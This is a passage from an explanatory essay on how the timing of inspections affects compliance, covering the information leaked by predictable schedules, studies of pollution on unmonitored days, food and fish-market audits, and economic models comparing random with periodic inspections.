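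The difference of 2.7 bits is the mutual information between the weekly audit draws and the time since the last inspection, summed over an average interval. An inspectee that knows only the 2% average rate has 0.141 bits of uncertainty about whether it will be inspected in a given week. Also knowing the time since the last inspection reduces this to 0.088 bits on average. The leak is therefore 0.054 bits a week, or 2.7 bits per inspection.

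This leak is very valuable to an inspectee that decides each week whether to violate. No inspection can come in the first 39 weeks, so no penalty can deter violations then. Perfect foresight would give the inspectee 49 safe weeks per inspection, so elapsed time provides 80% of that benefit while leaking 38% of the available bits.

The inspector can restore deterrence even with a maximum interval. Suppose it visits with a 1% chance each week and, if it hasn't visited before week 65, visits that week for certain. The average interval is 48 weeks. The table compares the schedules for an inspectee whose penalty is 99 times its gain, so the deterrence threshold is 1%.

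| Schedule | Entropy of the interval (bits) | Leak from elapsed time (bits per inspection) | Weeks per interval when violating pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly every 50 weeks | 0 | 7.1 | 49 |
| Any week from 40 to 60 | 4.4 | 2.7 | 39 |
| 1% each week, certain in week 65 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 2% each week | 7.1 | 0 | 0 |

The schedule with the 65-week limit leaks more bits than the uniform one, yet it deters this inspectee in every week. Most of the leaked information is that an inspection is certain in week 65, which does not help a violator. However, 53% of the inspections fall in that week, so an inspectee with a threshold above 1% could violate for most of the interval.

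### Pollution on days without monitoring

Some inspectors publish their whole schedule in advance. Under the US Clean Air Act, many monitoring sites measure airborne particles only once every six days, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the dates for the coming year. A secret random draw at the same rate would have 0.65 bits of entropy per day, but publishing the dates reduces this to zero.

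Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite measurements from 2001 to 2013 to compare particle pollution on monitored and unmonitored days near 1,193 sites that were monitored every sixth day. Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, a gap about as large as the difference between weekdays and weekends. It was roughly level across the five unmonitored days and dropped only on the sixth.

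Hardly anything else in nature or business follows a six-day cycle, so the monitoring calendar is the likely cause. Zou found no such gap around sites that measured pollution every day, or around more than 800 monitors that followed the six-day calendar but recorded pollutants with no legal limit. When a site closed, the gap around it disappeared because pollution rose on the days that would have been monitored and hardly changed on the others. Polluters had therefore been cutting emissions on monitored days without increasing them on other days to compensate.

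The gap was largest, at more than 7%, in counties whose average pollution the previous month had exceeded the annual legal standard. Zou found no gap when pollution was far below the standard. Counties that break the standard face costly restrictions, so local governments have a reason to act even if individual factories don't. On monitored days, cities were 10% more likely to issue a public warning asking residents to drive less and save energy. The increase accounts for about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data, so other responses probably contributed to the gap too.

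An average response of 1.6% is small, given that the monitoring schedule was completely predictable. Most of the many polluters in a county have little to gain from a good reading, and few can cut emissions for a single day. More frequent monitoring appeared to remove most of the response, since sites that measured every third day had a gap of less than 0.3%, which could be due to chance. Daily monitoring cost about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for the six-day schedule.

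Where local agencies operate the monitors, they can also influence the audit itself. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou tested whether monitors shut down more often on days with pollution alerts. A suspicious monitor in Jersey City collected 33% fewer samples on those days, and 14 metropolitan areas had clusters of monitors with similar patterns.

### Short warnings and learned schedules

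Even a few hours' notice can change what an inspector finds. Inspectors in Los Angeles County sometimes visit several food businesses at one address, such as a hotel or food court, on the same day. Once the first inspection starts, the other businesses can guess that they are next. *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance* (Makofske, 2018) compared each of 1,913 businesses with itself across 9,545 inspections. When a business was the only one inspected at its address that day, inspectors found 7.75% more violations, and 16.3% more of the most serious kind, than on shared days. The effect of a warning is probably larger, because the first business inspected on a shared day has no warning, and the records don't show which one it was.

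Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake each September, when the fish reproduces. In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) randomly assigned markets to predictable or unpredictable audits, and to more or less frequent ones, and sent mystery shoppers to try to buy the fish. Predictable audits became less effective over time, as vendors learned the schedule and moved their illegal sales to other days and markets.

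More frequent audits were also less effective than rarer ones. Each visit showed vendors how the inspectors searched, so vendors visited more often learned sooner how to avoid a fine, for example by hiding the fish and selling it on request. A random schedule hides only the timing of visits, so inspectees can still learn an inspector's methods.

### When predictable inspections are better

Random timing isn't always the best choice, because regulators use inspections to find problems as well as to encourage effort. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) model both purposes together in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*. A firm's quality switches between high and low at random moments, and effort makes high quality more likely. The firm earns more when the public thinks its quality is high, and each inspection publicly reveals its actual quality.

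Effort today pays off only if the quality it produces lasts until the next inspection. If τ is the time until then, the firm makes full effort as long as

E[e^(−(r+λ)τ)] ≥ q

at every moment. Here r is the rate at which the firm discounts future profits, λ is the rate at which quality changes, and q is higher when effort costs more. With random inspections at a constant rate m, the left-hand side is m/(m + r + λ), so the lowest sufficient rate is (r + λ)q/(1 − q). With fixed intervals, the condition is hardest to meet right after an inspection, and the longest allowable interval is ln(1/q)/(r + λ).

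For example, let r + λ be 1 per year and q be 0.5. Random timing then requires one inspection a year on average, while fixed timing requires one every 0.69 years, or 44% more inspections. Fixed timing requires more because it gives the firm a stronger incentive than it needs just before each inspection.

If regulators mainly want information, fixed intervals are better, because random timing sometimes produces a second visit soon after the first, from which they would learn little. Varas and colleagues show that when both purposes matter, the best policy may start with a "holiday" after each inspection, when no visit can occur. When the holiday ends, the regulator inspects some firms immediately and the rest at random times, with a constant chance of inspection from then on.

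In this model, the effects of effort last, so the holiday doesn't undermine deterrence. Those effects may not last in nursing homes. Gandhi and colleagues estimate that the current week's effort accounts for three-quarters of the effort that counts in an inspection, so a home can neglect care for months and still do well if it recovers in time. They also calculate that regulators should prefer the current timing to random timing only if they value one percentage point of information at more than about 62 lives a year.

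Fixed dates can also have practical advantages. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses outside reviews of AI developers, points out that periodic reviews are easier to plan and staff. It also warns that developers could use the time before a review to curate documents or influence how employees behave, and considers unannounced random checks as one alternative.

Predictability does less harm when violations leave lasting evidence. An entrepreneur who diverts investors' money may leave a trail in the accounts that an auditor can find months later, so knowing the audit date doesn't make it safe to divert money before then. If every inspection reveals all past violations and any violation found ends the project, fixed and random timing can work equally well.

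Whether fixed or random timing is cheaper depends on the work being inspected. An entrepreneur who neglects a start-up delays its success, and so expects the project to still be running at the next audit, even a distant one. Fixed intervals are then the cheapest deterrent. A bank that neglects its risks may collapse before a distant audit, so only an early audit is much of a threat. Random timing is cheaper there, because an audit could always come soon. If inspections can miss past violations, a repeat visit soon after a clean result is usually wasted, and the best random schedule again begins with a period without inspections.
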